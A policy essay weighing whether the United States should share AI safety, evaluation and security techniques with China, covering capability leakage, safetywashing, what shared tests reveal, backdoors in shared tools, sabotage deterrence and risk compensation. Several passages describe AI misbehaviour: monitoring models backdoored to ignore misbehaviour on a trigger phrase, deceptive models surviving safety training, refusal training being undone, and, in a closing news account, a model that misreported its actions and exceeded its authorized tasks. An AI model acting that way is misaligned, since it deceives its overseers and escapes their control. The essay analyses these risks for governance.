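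Efficiency gains help a developer with few chips more than one with many. If a new design needs a third less computing power, a laboratory can do with 100 chips what used to take 150. American companies would also benefit, but export controls have made chips scarcer for their Chinese competitors. A government that tightened its chip controls while sharing interpretability research could partly offset the effect of those controls.

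Sharing security techniques does much less to make a rival's AI more capable, because protecting a model's weights better does not improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues also think that methods for confirming how much computing power a developer used in training would probably do nothing to advance the best models.

### Whether safer models are also more capable

Sharing only techniques that raise scores on safety tests would limit a rival's capability gains only if the tests measured something other than capability.

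In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this using 26 chat models. They gave each model a single capability score based on a dozen tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results on those tests. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

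| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| It gives answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| It resists attempts by another model to trick it into harmful answers | TAP | −42.8% |
| It does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
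| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked capability. They call presenting a gain in capability as an advance in safety "safetywashing." In an exchange between rivals, a receiving state that wanted capability could ask for it in the name of safety, and the sender might not notice if it looked only at ethics or truthfulness scores.

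These correlations compare different models, so they do not show what a safety technique does to any one of them. Larger models usually do better on TruthfulQA, but a technique that improves a model's TruthfulQA score will not necessarily make it more capable. The models are also old, and some, such as Llama-3 70B, are far weaker than today's.

Later studies of newer models reach a similar conclusion. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. These results held for models released before and after October 2024. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception and did measure something distinct,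 but models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

How a safety test is scored can change how closely its results track general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which models judge whether AI agents' recorded actions were safe. Scores had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge when recognising safe and unsafe behaviour counted equally, but 0.16 when only recognising safe behaviour counted. Among the first nine models they tested, the second correlation had been 0.85. A government that relied on a small study could easily misjudge which safety tests are independent of general capability.

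Tests of how AI agents behave also give conflicting results on whether more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between how highly users rated a model and how safely it behaved. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that use computers for long tasks, the more capable agents were generally safer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) compared two models from one company on questions about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

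Nobody can therefore say in general how much capability a given improvement in safety brings. A government would have to measure each technique's effects separately by testing the same model before and after applying it.

### Sheehan's 25-to-2 rule

Sheehan would probably share a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable. He accepts that testing for an ability can be close to building it, and says that any discussions would need to watch the balance closely, but he does not say how to measure it.

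*ReSI* comes close to measuring what his rule requires. Its researchers applied their safety training to four models and tested each before and after. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, three of the models changed by between −0.90 and +2.30 percentage points, and the fourth lost more. All four became slightly worse at following instructions, by 1.31 to 2.07 points. So 2% is a realistic figure for leakage from safety training, but it is near the top of the MMLU-Pro range, and some models became less capable. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance could explain differences of a point or two.

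If these results are typical, sharing safety training would do little to make a rival's AI more capable. It would also be weak evidence of peaceful intent, because the leakage is far below the roughly 12% at which the dominance-seeking state in the earlier example would refuse to share.

Sheehan's two percentages could mean very different things. A technique that cuts successful attacks on a model from 40 in 100 to 30 in 100 makes it 25% safer by one reasonable measure, but so does one that cuts them from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100. The result may also depend on language. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), attacks on ten leading models succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 48.3% in Spanish, though some of that gap may reflect differences between countries. An American technique that worked well in English might do less for a model used mostly in Chinese.

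A capability percentage is even harder to interpret. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, whose zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, so 2% of its score is 3 points. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes 3 points about two and a half months of progress. If Epoch AI added 100 to every score, the models would be no different, but 2% of GPT-5's score would be 5 points, or more than four months of progress.

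Expressing leakage in months of lead would be more useful. If a technique moves Chinese models forward by two and a half months, it uses up about a third of a seven-month lead but less than a fifth of a 14-month one. Whether sharing it is reasonable or reckless could therefore change from year to year as the lead changes.

The rule also covers only one technique at a time. Suppose the United States shares ten techniques with China, each of which removes a quarter of a model's remaining dangerous failures and makes it 2% more capable. The first technique would prevent 25 of every 100 original failures, but the tenth would prevent only about 2, because few would be left. Each would still add 2%, so Chinese models would end up about 22% more capable. A government that used the 25-to-2 rule to approve every technique would accept the same 2% capability gain each time for a smaller and smaller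 reduction in failures.

Capability and safety gains can also work against each other within one model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, warns that better reasoning makes the model's dangerous answers, such as plans for making explosives, more practical to carry out if someone tricks it into giving them. Some of a 2% gain in capability could therefore help the people the safety technique was meant to stop.

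Other countries would benefit too, since improvements to China's open-weight models would spread to everyone who downloads them. The safety improvements may not spread with them. AISI notes that anyone with access to a model's weights can often undo refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. A criminal could therefore remove the 25% safety improvement while keeping the 2% capability improvement.

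### How long the American lead is

According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. People often confuse this with comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But Alibaba has kept some of its Qwen models closed, and American companies such as Google and OpenAI have released some open-weight models.

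Epoch AI made both comparisons on its general index, and in October 2026 its *Open-weight models* page reported the gap on a separate index for cyber abilities. In July, AISI published its own tests of hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | Models compared | Ability measured | Average or range of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | General | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
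| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, and earlier closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight, and earlier closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. On short exercises, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models released four months earlier, but on simulated attacks like "The Last Ones" it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, which may have made them look slightly weaker than they are.

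Other evidence suggests that the gap is wider. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found it well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private test results and argues that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post also acknowledges that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them in a degraded form and make the gap look wider than it is.

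All these estimates compare models that companies have released or let others test, so they leave out whatever American laboratories are keeping private. They are also little help in estimating how long a Chinese laboratory would take to discover a particular safety technique, which is the figure that matters most when deciding whether to share it.

### Whether the rival would find the methods anyway

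Critics of secrecy argue that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of what American researchers know, so withholding a technique only delays them. RAND partly agrees but argues that a lead of only a few months could still be important, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster.

At the recent rate of progress, the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 8 points in seven months, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress became three times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal about 24 points. A laboratory that used its best models to speed up its own research might extend that lead further. RAND's argument is therefore strongest if AI starts to improve itself quickly, and weakest if progress continues at its present pace and Chinese laboratories stay four to seven months behind.

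But delaying the release of a safety technique also delays its benefits. If Chinese researchers would otherwise discover it in seven months, keeping it secret until then preserves an American advantage but leaves Chinese models less safe. If they would discover it next month, sharing it now would give away very little but also prevent very few accidents.

It also weakens the signal, because even a government bent on dominance would lose only a month's advantage by making the gift.

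How quickly a rival can catch up depends on the kind of technique. A published alignment method is easy to copy, like the first nuclear locks, as DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI suggests. Methods that depend on experience running very large models may be harder to copy, like the later locks, so an American laboratory would give up more by teaching them.

The United States may not always be the one deciding whether to share. Sheehan notes how inventive Chinese researchers have been with much less computing power. If the next important safety technique comes from a Chinese laboratory, Beijing will have to choose between keeping a few months' lead and helping make American models safer.

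## What evaluations and security tools reveal about the state that shares them

Sharing a safety technique can harm the sender even if it doesn't improve the rival's AI. If American officials gave Beijing a hacking test modelled on the computers that run an American water system, Chinese officials would learn a good deal about that system.

Exposing secrets is one of four risks that Bucknall and colleagues identify in cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The secrets are often about something other than AI, such as weapons or power grids. Cooperation may also advance the most capable AI in the world, help the rival catch up, or give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way to enter or control a program) in software that both sides use.

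### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues rated each risk for evaluations, verification mechanisms, protocols and infrastructure. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are agreed written procedures, for instance on which accidents a developer must report. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use.

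| Kind of work | Advances the best AI | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

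Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because writing one mostly means recording what both sides already know. For the same reason, the work is almost no evidence of good intent. A state can still use protocols to its own advantage. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over national ones, and Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese actors have used this as a pretext for making foreign companies follow standards that Chinese actors largely wrote, though the researchers regard such cases as exceptions.

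Verification does almost as well because a verifier only has to confirm a claim. If American officials declare that a data centre holds 50,000 chips, a Chinese inspector just needs to check the number. The danger is that the inspector also sees other things on the way in, such as the security systems. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, dealt with the same problem by allowing only certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

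Infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A partner could use computers bought for safety research to develop something harmful, although the other side would be more likely to notice if the system were shared.

These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, who did not measure how much leaked in any past exchange or define where minimal risk becomes moderate. None of them lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might well have rated backdoors as a greater danger. They also set aside benefits, so a low rating may only mean that the work wouldn't achieve much.

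*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several countries, cites Bucknall and colleagues when it lists areas where competitors could cooperate. It includes certain verification mechanisms and risk-management standards, but also certain risk evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues had considered harder to cooperate on. Whether the two papers disagree depends largely on which evaluations the agenda means.

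### How a test gives away secrets

A test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs correct answers, or a judge who knows them. In chemistry and biology, some of the people best able to write such a test learned the subject in government defence laboratories. They would tend to focus on what a model couldn't find in a textbook, so even if every question were unclassified, the questions together could show a rival's experts where the secret knowledge begins.

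The choice of questions can also show what the state fears. If a biological test focuses on one disease, a reader might guess that the country has little vaccine against it. Cyber tests can reveal even more. Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks, so a realistic test would reveal some of the country's weak points.

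Sharing a test can also reveal how capable the sender's own AI is. Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that some lessons about testing apply only to models above a certain level of ability, so sharing them implies having such a model. If a company mentions that it has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models are close to posing it. A rival that learned of a strong American cyber defence could spend more on attacking it, compete in some other way, or act more boldly once it knew what it faced.

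Such disclosure could sometimes calm a rival. National security agencies tend to assume the worst about a rival, and a government that overestimates its rival's AI may race against capabilities the rival doesn't have. But the theoretical results are mixed. Guest and Williams cite two formal models of AI races. In the earlier model, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while in the later one this happens only where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

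Sheehan proposes judging a rival's competence by asking how its tests work, but an answer detailed enough to be useful might also reveal what the rival's best unreleased model can do.

Guest and Williams suggest choosing among tests by separating offensive abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, from abilities that would help a model escape human oversight, such as copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control. A rival that learned how testers draw out offensive abilities could use those abilities against the sender, but it is hard to see how it could attack anyone with a model that escapes its own operators. Sheehan's two examples of valuable tests, for discovering new pathogens and for evading an operator's control, therefore fall into different categories.

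Guest and Williams warn that tests of whether a model can copy itself and keep running might also help developers build better AI agents for any purpose, much as developers can use other tests as training targets.

Guest and Williams also mention a harsher reason to withhold offensive tests. A state may prefer that its rival be unable to measure the offensive abilities of the rival's own models, since it is hard to plan around a weapon of unknown strength. But a laboratory that can't tell whether its model would help a terrorist has less reason to secure it. Which consideration matters more depends on whether the sender fears an attack by China or an accident there. Guest and Williams accept that sharing could be worthwhile if the rival seemed likely enough to cause an accident and unlikely enough to attack, but they do not try to say when a rival would meet those conditions.

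Exposing secrets harms the sender, but that harm doesn't make shared research a more convincing sign of peaceful intent. A security-seeking state, which worries about being attacked, loses at least as much by showing where it is vulnerable as a dominance-seeking state does. An excellent test of offensive abilities may also alarm the receiver, because it shows how much the sender knows about those abilities.

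General testing software avoids nearly all of these problems. Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed, gives tasks to a model, records what it does and scores the results. The tester has to supply any sensitive tasks, so sharing the software reveals almost none of a government's secrets. Singapore's Project Moonshot does a similar job, and an international network of government safety institutes used both in a joint trial in 2024. But anyone can already download Inspect, so an American offer to share it with Beijing would give up nothing.

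### Helping a rival guard its models

Security techniques pose a different problem, because the United States has a selfish reason to help Chinese developers keep thieves out. Criminals who stole the weights of a powerful Chinese model could use it against American hospitals as easily as Chinese ones. The United States had the same reason to tell the Soviets about nuclear locks.

A state that shares security research has to be careful not to expose its own defences. Guest and Williams think that detailed information about how a developer protects its model weights could help someone get around those protections. Bucknall and colleagues would have each country keep its actual defences confidential and cooperate on general standards. These might include methods that let an outsider confirm that a developer's protections are adequate without seeing the weights. Countries already cooperate this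 way on encryption standards.

A security measure that stops criminals may also stop American spies. If two employees must approve every copy of a model's weights, a gang that has bribed one of them cannot copy the weights, and neither can an intelligence agency that has recruited one.

What evaluations and security tools reveal about a state matters to a scheme that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state that saw its rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and covert attacks that spoil a training run, and in the extreme it could attack the data centre itself. If each side expects this, neither has much to gain from trying.

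The threat works only if each side can see what the other is building and reach it, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the powers to reach understandings against fortifying data centres. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They want developers to protect models from terrorists and disloyal staff, but they consider security that could stop a superpower implausible. They also want the United States to urge China to safeguard its AI chips, and compare this to the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which Americans helped secure Soviet weapons and nuclear material after the Cold War.

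Under this scheme, helping China keep out thieves makes everyone safer, but helping it keep out the National Security Agency removes a restraint on both sides. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, describes the narrow range of security this requires, strong enough to stop non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project. It is hard to see how two governments could keep every laboratory within that range, especially as criminals get better tools.

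The difficulty recalls Reagan's offer at Reykjavik to share missile defences with the Soviet Union, when he argued that a shield everyone had would threaten no one. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat is the AI projects inside the data centres, and good security around every data centre would protect them. If both countries had it, each would be freer to race and less able to find out whether the other was racing.

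Sharing strong security, however, is one of the better ways a state could signal peaceful intent. Suppose that, whatever its aims, the United States values being trusted at 10 and keeping thieves away from Chinese models at 3. Losing access to Chinese projects would be twice as bad for a dominance-seeking government as for a security-seeking one, because the dominance-seeker would use that access to hold China back. Sharing a simple rule against bribed employees might mean a loss of 1 for the security-seeker and 2 for the dominance-seeker, so both would share it. Sharing a technique that shut American spies out might mean losses of 8 and 16. The security-seeker would still come out ahead by 5, but the dominance-seeker would end up 3 worse off, so it would keep the technique to itself. Sharing the technique would therefore be convincing evidence of peaceful intent, and it wouldn't make any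 Chinese model more capable.

That result depends on the security-seeker valuing access less than a government bent on dominance does. A peaceful government might count on sabotage as its last means of stopping a reckless Chinese project, as MAIM suggests it should. It would then value access about as much as the other government does, and neither would give it up.

Critics have several reasons to doubt that MAIM would work, and if it wouldn't, a government would lose less by giving up access. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such deterrence works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who hasn't been told. It also predicts that the arrangement would be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. If the stand-off did last for years, each side would want AI systems that strongly favoured it while policing the other's,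 which could make the systems more dangerous.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether threats of sabotage would keep rival states in a stable stand-off. A state has to detect a forbidden project and disrupt it before it succeeds. A huge training run might be easy enough to spot, but if a little extra training could give an existing model a dangerous ability, the rival might have no warning. Sabotage may also get harder each time, since the victim can fix the weaknesses an attack exposes. Leaders may not dare to destroy a data centre in peacetime, which would make the threat a poor deterrent. Even a stable stand-off would leave the danger of accidents, because countries that had given up on domination could still rush to build powerful AI for profit.

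If these criticisms are right, sharing strong security tools is less dangerous, but it is also weaker evidence of peaceful intent. A government seeking dominance would give up little by helping to protect a Chinese project that American sabotage could not have stopped.

Many people in the field want to make sabotage harder. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. If the United States pursued that aim and kept its best defences to itself, Chinese leaders could no longer sabotage the American project, while their own would remain vulnerable. Soviet leaders had a similar fear about the missile shield. Sharing the defences would remove that complaint, but neither state could then sabotage the other's project.

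### Backdoors in shared tools

AI security tools can reassure Beijing only if Chinese engineers are willing to install them. Pakistani officials feared that American locks for nuclear weapons would contain a hidden kill switch, and AI security tools can raise the same suspicion. A program that guards a model's weights has to run on or near the systems that hold them, so a backdoor could let the sender copy the model or shut it down.

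If two rivals jointly develop a tool for checking compliance with an agreement, each has reason to fear that the other could secretly build in a way to appear compliant while cheating. Bucknall and colleagues call this a "verification backdoor". They think it would be much harder to hide in some tools than in others, and they propose developing the tools in the open, publishing the code and paying outsiders who find flaws in it.

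Publishing the code helps a great deal, but reading it is not enough. The program that runs on a computer is translated from source code, and a dishonest supplier could publish clean code while delivering a program built from different code. A careful receiver would therefore build the program from the published code and check that the result matches what the supplier sent.

Even when a tool's code is public, someone has to look in the right place to find a backdoor. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found one in XZ Utils, a free compression tool used across the Linux operating system, after noticing that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than usual. The contributor who planted it had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, and part of the backdoor appeared only in the packaged releases, not in the public code. A rival's intelligence service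 would have good reason to be just as patient, and a state receiving its tools could not count on a similar chance discovery.

The safest course is for the receiver to write its own version of a tool from a published description, as Soviet engineers had to do if they wanted a nuclear lock. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let the observed country inspect the visiting aircraft before takeoff or supply its own for the flight. But writing one's own version takes skill and time, and it works best for simple tools.

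Open publication helps much less with safety tools that contain AI models, such as one that monitors another model for misbehaviour. Nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code line by line. A monitoring model could pass every test and still ignore misbehaviour whenever a certain phrase appeared. Guest and Williams cite research in which deceptive language models stayed deceptive after their developers applied existing safety techniques. Chinese engineers could avoid the problem by training their own monitoring model with the American method, if they had the data and the chips.

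Suspicion is also easy to create. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang observe that a company could announce that its model's weights contain a backdoor, whether or not they do. Anyone who then obtained the weights would have to wonder whether the claim was true. An official in either country who wanted to wreck an exchange could cast similar doubt on a shared tool by starting a rumour, which the receiver might never be able to disprove.

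Chips are harder to check than software, because a country can rebuild a program in an afternoon but very few countries can manufacture an advanced chip. Export controls aim to keep China from becoming one of them. Some proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on mechanisms inside the chips that report how a data centre is using them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open how a coalition of governments could confirm that these mechanisms contain no backdoors, but says governments would probably have to do the testing.

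## Whether safer AI leads a rival to deploy it faster

A safety tool that works can endanger the state that shared it, because the receiver may then use its AI more often or in settings it previously considered too risky. Economists call this risk compensation, meaning that people take more risks once a safety measure makes each risky act less dangerous.

### From seat belts to nuclear locks

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to install seat belts for every occupant, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features. The economist Sam Peltzman found that road deaths did not fall, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman argued that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. He thought extra deaths among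 pedestrians and others outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

Later researchers disputed this result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other studies had found large reductions in occupant deaths, and that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took some extra risks, but the protection from the safety devices appeared to "swamp" this effect.

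AI developers might offset more of a safety gain than drivers do, because a developer tests its models and knows how often they fail, while few drivers think about their steering column. A state that shares safety techniques is also like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study, since it gets none of the benefit when its rival deploys AI faster but may be harmed.

RAND makes the same comparison, warning that "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously. It cites the precedent of Pakistan, where American officials feared that better control over launches would encourage the government to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk. A government without locks on its weapons can prevent an unauthorised launch by storing warheads apart from missiles, but it will then be slow to answer an attack. With locks, it can keep the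 weapons assembled. The same reasoning applied to the Soviet Union when the Americans told it about permissive action links, as these locks are called.

One reply is that Pakistan would assemble its weapons if it expected an attack, with or without locks, and that is when a frightened officer would be most dangerous. Suppose it assembles them for 20 days of crisis a year, and a lock cuts the daily danger of unauthorised use by nine tenths. If Pakistan then keeps them assembled for 100 days a year, the total danger is the same as for 10 days without locks, half of what it was. The lock would make unauthorised use more likely only if Pakistan kept them assembled for more than 200 days a year.

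The reply is weaker against the danger that leaders will order a launch because of a false alarm. A lock stops an officer who has no code, but it doesn't stop those leaders, and they can launch more quickly if the weapons are always ready.

### How much extra use cancels a safety gain

The same calculation applies to AI. Chinese power companies might let an AI system adjust their grids 10,000 times a year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that any adjustment causes a serious failure. They should expect one serious failure a year. If an American technique halves the chance and the companies double their use to 20,000 adjustments, they should still expect one. At 15,000 adjustments they should expect 0.75, and at 30,000 they should expect 1.5.

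In general, if a technique removes a share *r* of failures, it reduces the total number as long as use grows by less than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - r}$$

If a technique removes 90% of failures, use can grow tenfold before total failures return to their earlier level. If it makes a model only 25% safer, as in Sheehan's example, use can grow by just a third. Extra use is therefore most likely to cancel out small improvements, which are also the ones governments would find easiest to share.

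This calculation treats all uses as equally dangerous, but the new ones may be worse. RAND expects China to apply more reliable AI to strategic and safety-critical work, both civilian and military. The halved failure rate might persuade the Chinese army to use the system 1,000 times a year to interpret warnings of attack. If a failure there does 20 times as much harm as a grid failure, the expected harm each year equals that of 1.5 grid failures, with 0.5 from the power companies and 1 from the army. Expected harm would then be 50% higher than before, although use had grown by only 10%.

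The calculation also counts only accidents. A hacking system that always breaks into the network its operators choose has no accidents, and it is more dangerous to the United States than one that often fails. If one in every 100 uses of Chinese AI is a cyberattack on an American target, then when use grows from 10,000 to 15,000, attacks rise from 100 to 150 while expected accidents fall from 1 to 0.75. The United States is better off only if an accident is more than 200 times as bad for it as an attack, which may be true of an engineered pandemic but is unlikely for a power cut in Sichuan.

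### What models of an AI race predict

These sums take the amount of extra use as given. Race models try to work out how much risk competitors would choose to take.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, so taking fewer precautions raises its score. The team with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

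Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows anyone's ability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows them all. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum ability (*μ*) | Enmity | No abilities known | Own ability known | All abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
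| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether cutting a precaution would change the result has less reason to cut it. When everyone knows all the abilities, the danger depends on how close the race is. If enmity is 1 and the second team is 0.2 behind, the second team can win by choosing a safety level slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's. This stops being worthwhile only when the leader's own safety level is down to 0.2, so the leader chooses that level and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If the gap is 1 or more, the leader can take full precautions.

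A technical exchange could therefore calm two rivals if it showed that their AI capabilities were far apart, but alarm them if it showed they were close. Chinese models seem to be within a few months of American ones on many tests, so alarm is the greater worry.

But Armstrong and colleagues also recommend sharing technology or discoveries between nations, along with other ways of building trust, because lower enmity always reduces the danger in their model. Sharing can also reveal each side's ability, which can increase the danger, so the overall effect depends on whether it reassures the rivals. In the table's third row, an exchange that revealed each side's ability without reassuring anyone would raise the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. If it also halved the enmity between them, the chance would fall to 23%.

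In this simple model, each team chooses its precautions only once, and a safety technique cannot improve the trade-off between safety and speed. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), drops both restrictions. Here, two states, one ahead of the other, compete over many rounds to be first to use a dangerous technology successfully. In each round, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer one if it knows enough, or wait in the hope of learning more. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger. A disaster hurts both states equally and is worse than losing the race.

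In their example with low enmity, where losing is 0.3 times as bad as a disaster, both states initially wait if deploying the most capable version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster each time. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. A safety technique that lowered the chance from 22% to 15% would take them from one kind of behaviour to the other. Solving the model with the rest of their settings gives the chance that the whole race ends in disaster:

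| Enmity | When each full deployment carries a 22% risk | When it carries a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 16% |

With low enmity, the safety technique roughly quadruples the danger. Without it, both states would often wait until the leader reached full knowledge, and then nobody would run any risk. Even if the technique cut the risk of each deployment to 5%, the lowest figure the example allows, the total danger would still be about 5%. With high enmity, both states are already deploying their most capable versions, so the same technique cuts the danger by a third.

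Sharing safety research is thus safest with a rival that is already reckless. Stafford and colleagues give autonomous weapons as an example where safer technology could lead states to take more risks. Major powers have held back fully autonomous robots for fear of horrific mistakes, and partial safety improvements might persuade them to deploy the robots. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it would sometimes be better to share research only once it can reduce the risk substantially, or to make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. They do not conclude that sharing is generally harmful, and in their model lower enmity never increases the danger.

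In Stafford and colleagues' model, capability leakage can sometimes make a race safer. A hostile, fairly capable laggard may gamble on a dangerous system because it can't win any other way. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a system it understands better, and the danger falls. China, a few months behind, could be that laggard. But help can also turn a state that had given up into a serious competitor, which makes the race more dangerous. They warn against using the model to decide whom to help, and would rather governments reduced enmity or discouraged both sides from deploying.

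An experiment gives some reason to expect less risk compensation than the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and the maximum private risk varied across three groups. The state of the race explained unsafe choices, while the level of risk and the players' own attitudes to risk did not. If governments behaved the same way, sharing or withholding a safety technique would have little effect on how much risk they took. But the participants were individuals in a simplified game, and a ministry has more time to study how dangerous a system is.

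*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an agreement among firms to pace AI development, in which each firm sees its rivals' internal AI systems only after a delay. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more tempting. So although knowing a rival's abilities can make an unrestrained race worse, it can also help hold an agreement together. This favours waiting until two countries have agreed on limits before exchanging the most revealing information.

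An agreement could also address risk compensation directly. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return.

### Whether safety problems hold back releases

Risk compensation can speed up deployment only if fear of failure was slowing it down, as it sometimes does at OpenAI. On 28 September 2026 the company said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some of them it did not accurately report what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

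An alignment technique that kept Astra within its permissions might have let OpenAI release the model on time. OpenAI had designed Astra to do more complex work with less human help, so the release would have put a more independent agent into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool. That agent would have been safer than the one OpenAI shelved, but users would also have trusted it with more.

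Safety may not have been the only reason for the decision. OpenAI announced it the day before technology executives were due to meet Trump, when their companies faced new pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The Free Press Journal calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

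In a milder case in July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*. The company released its open models a few weeks later.

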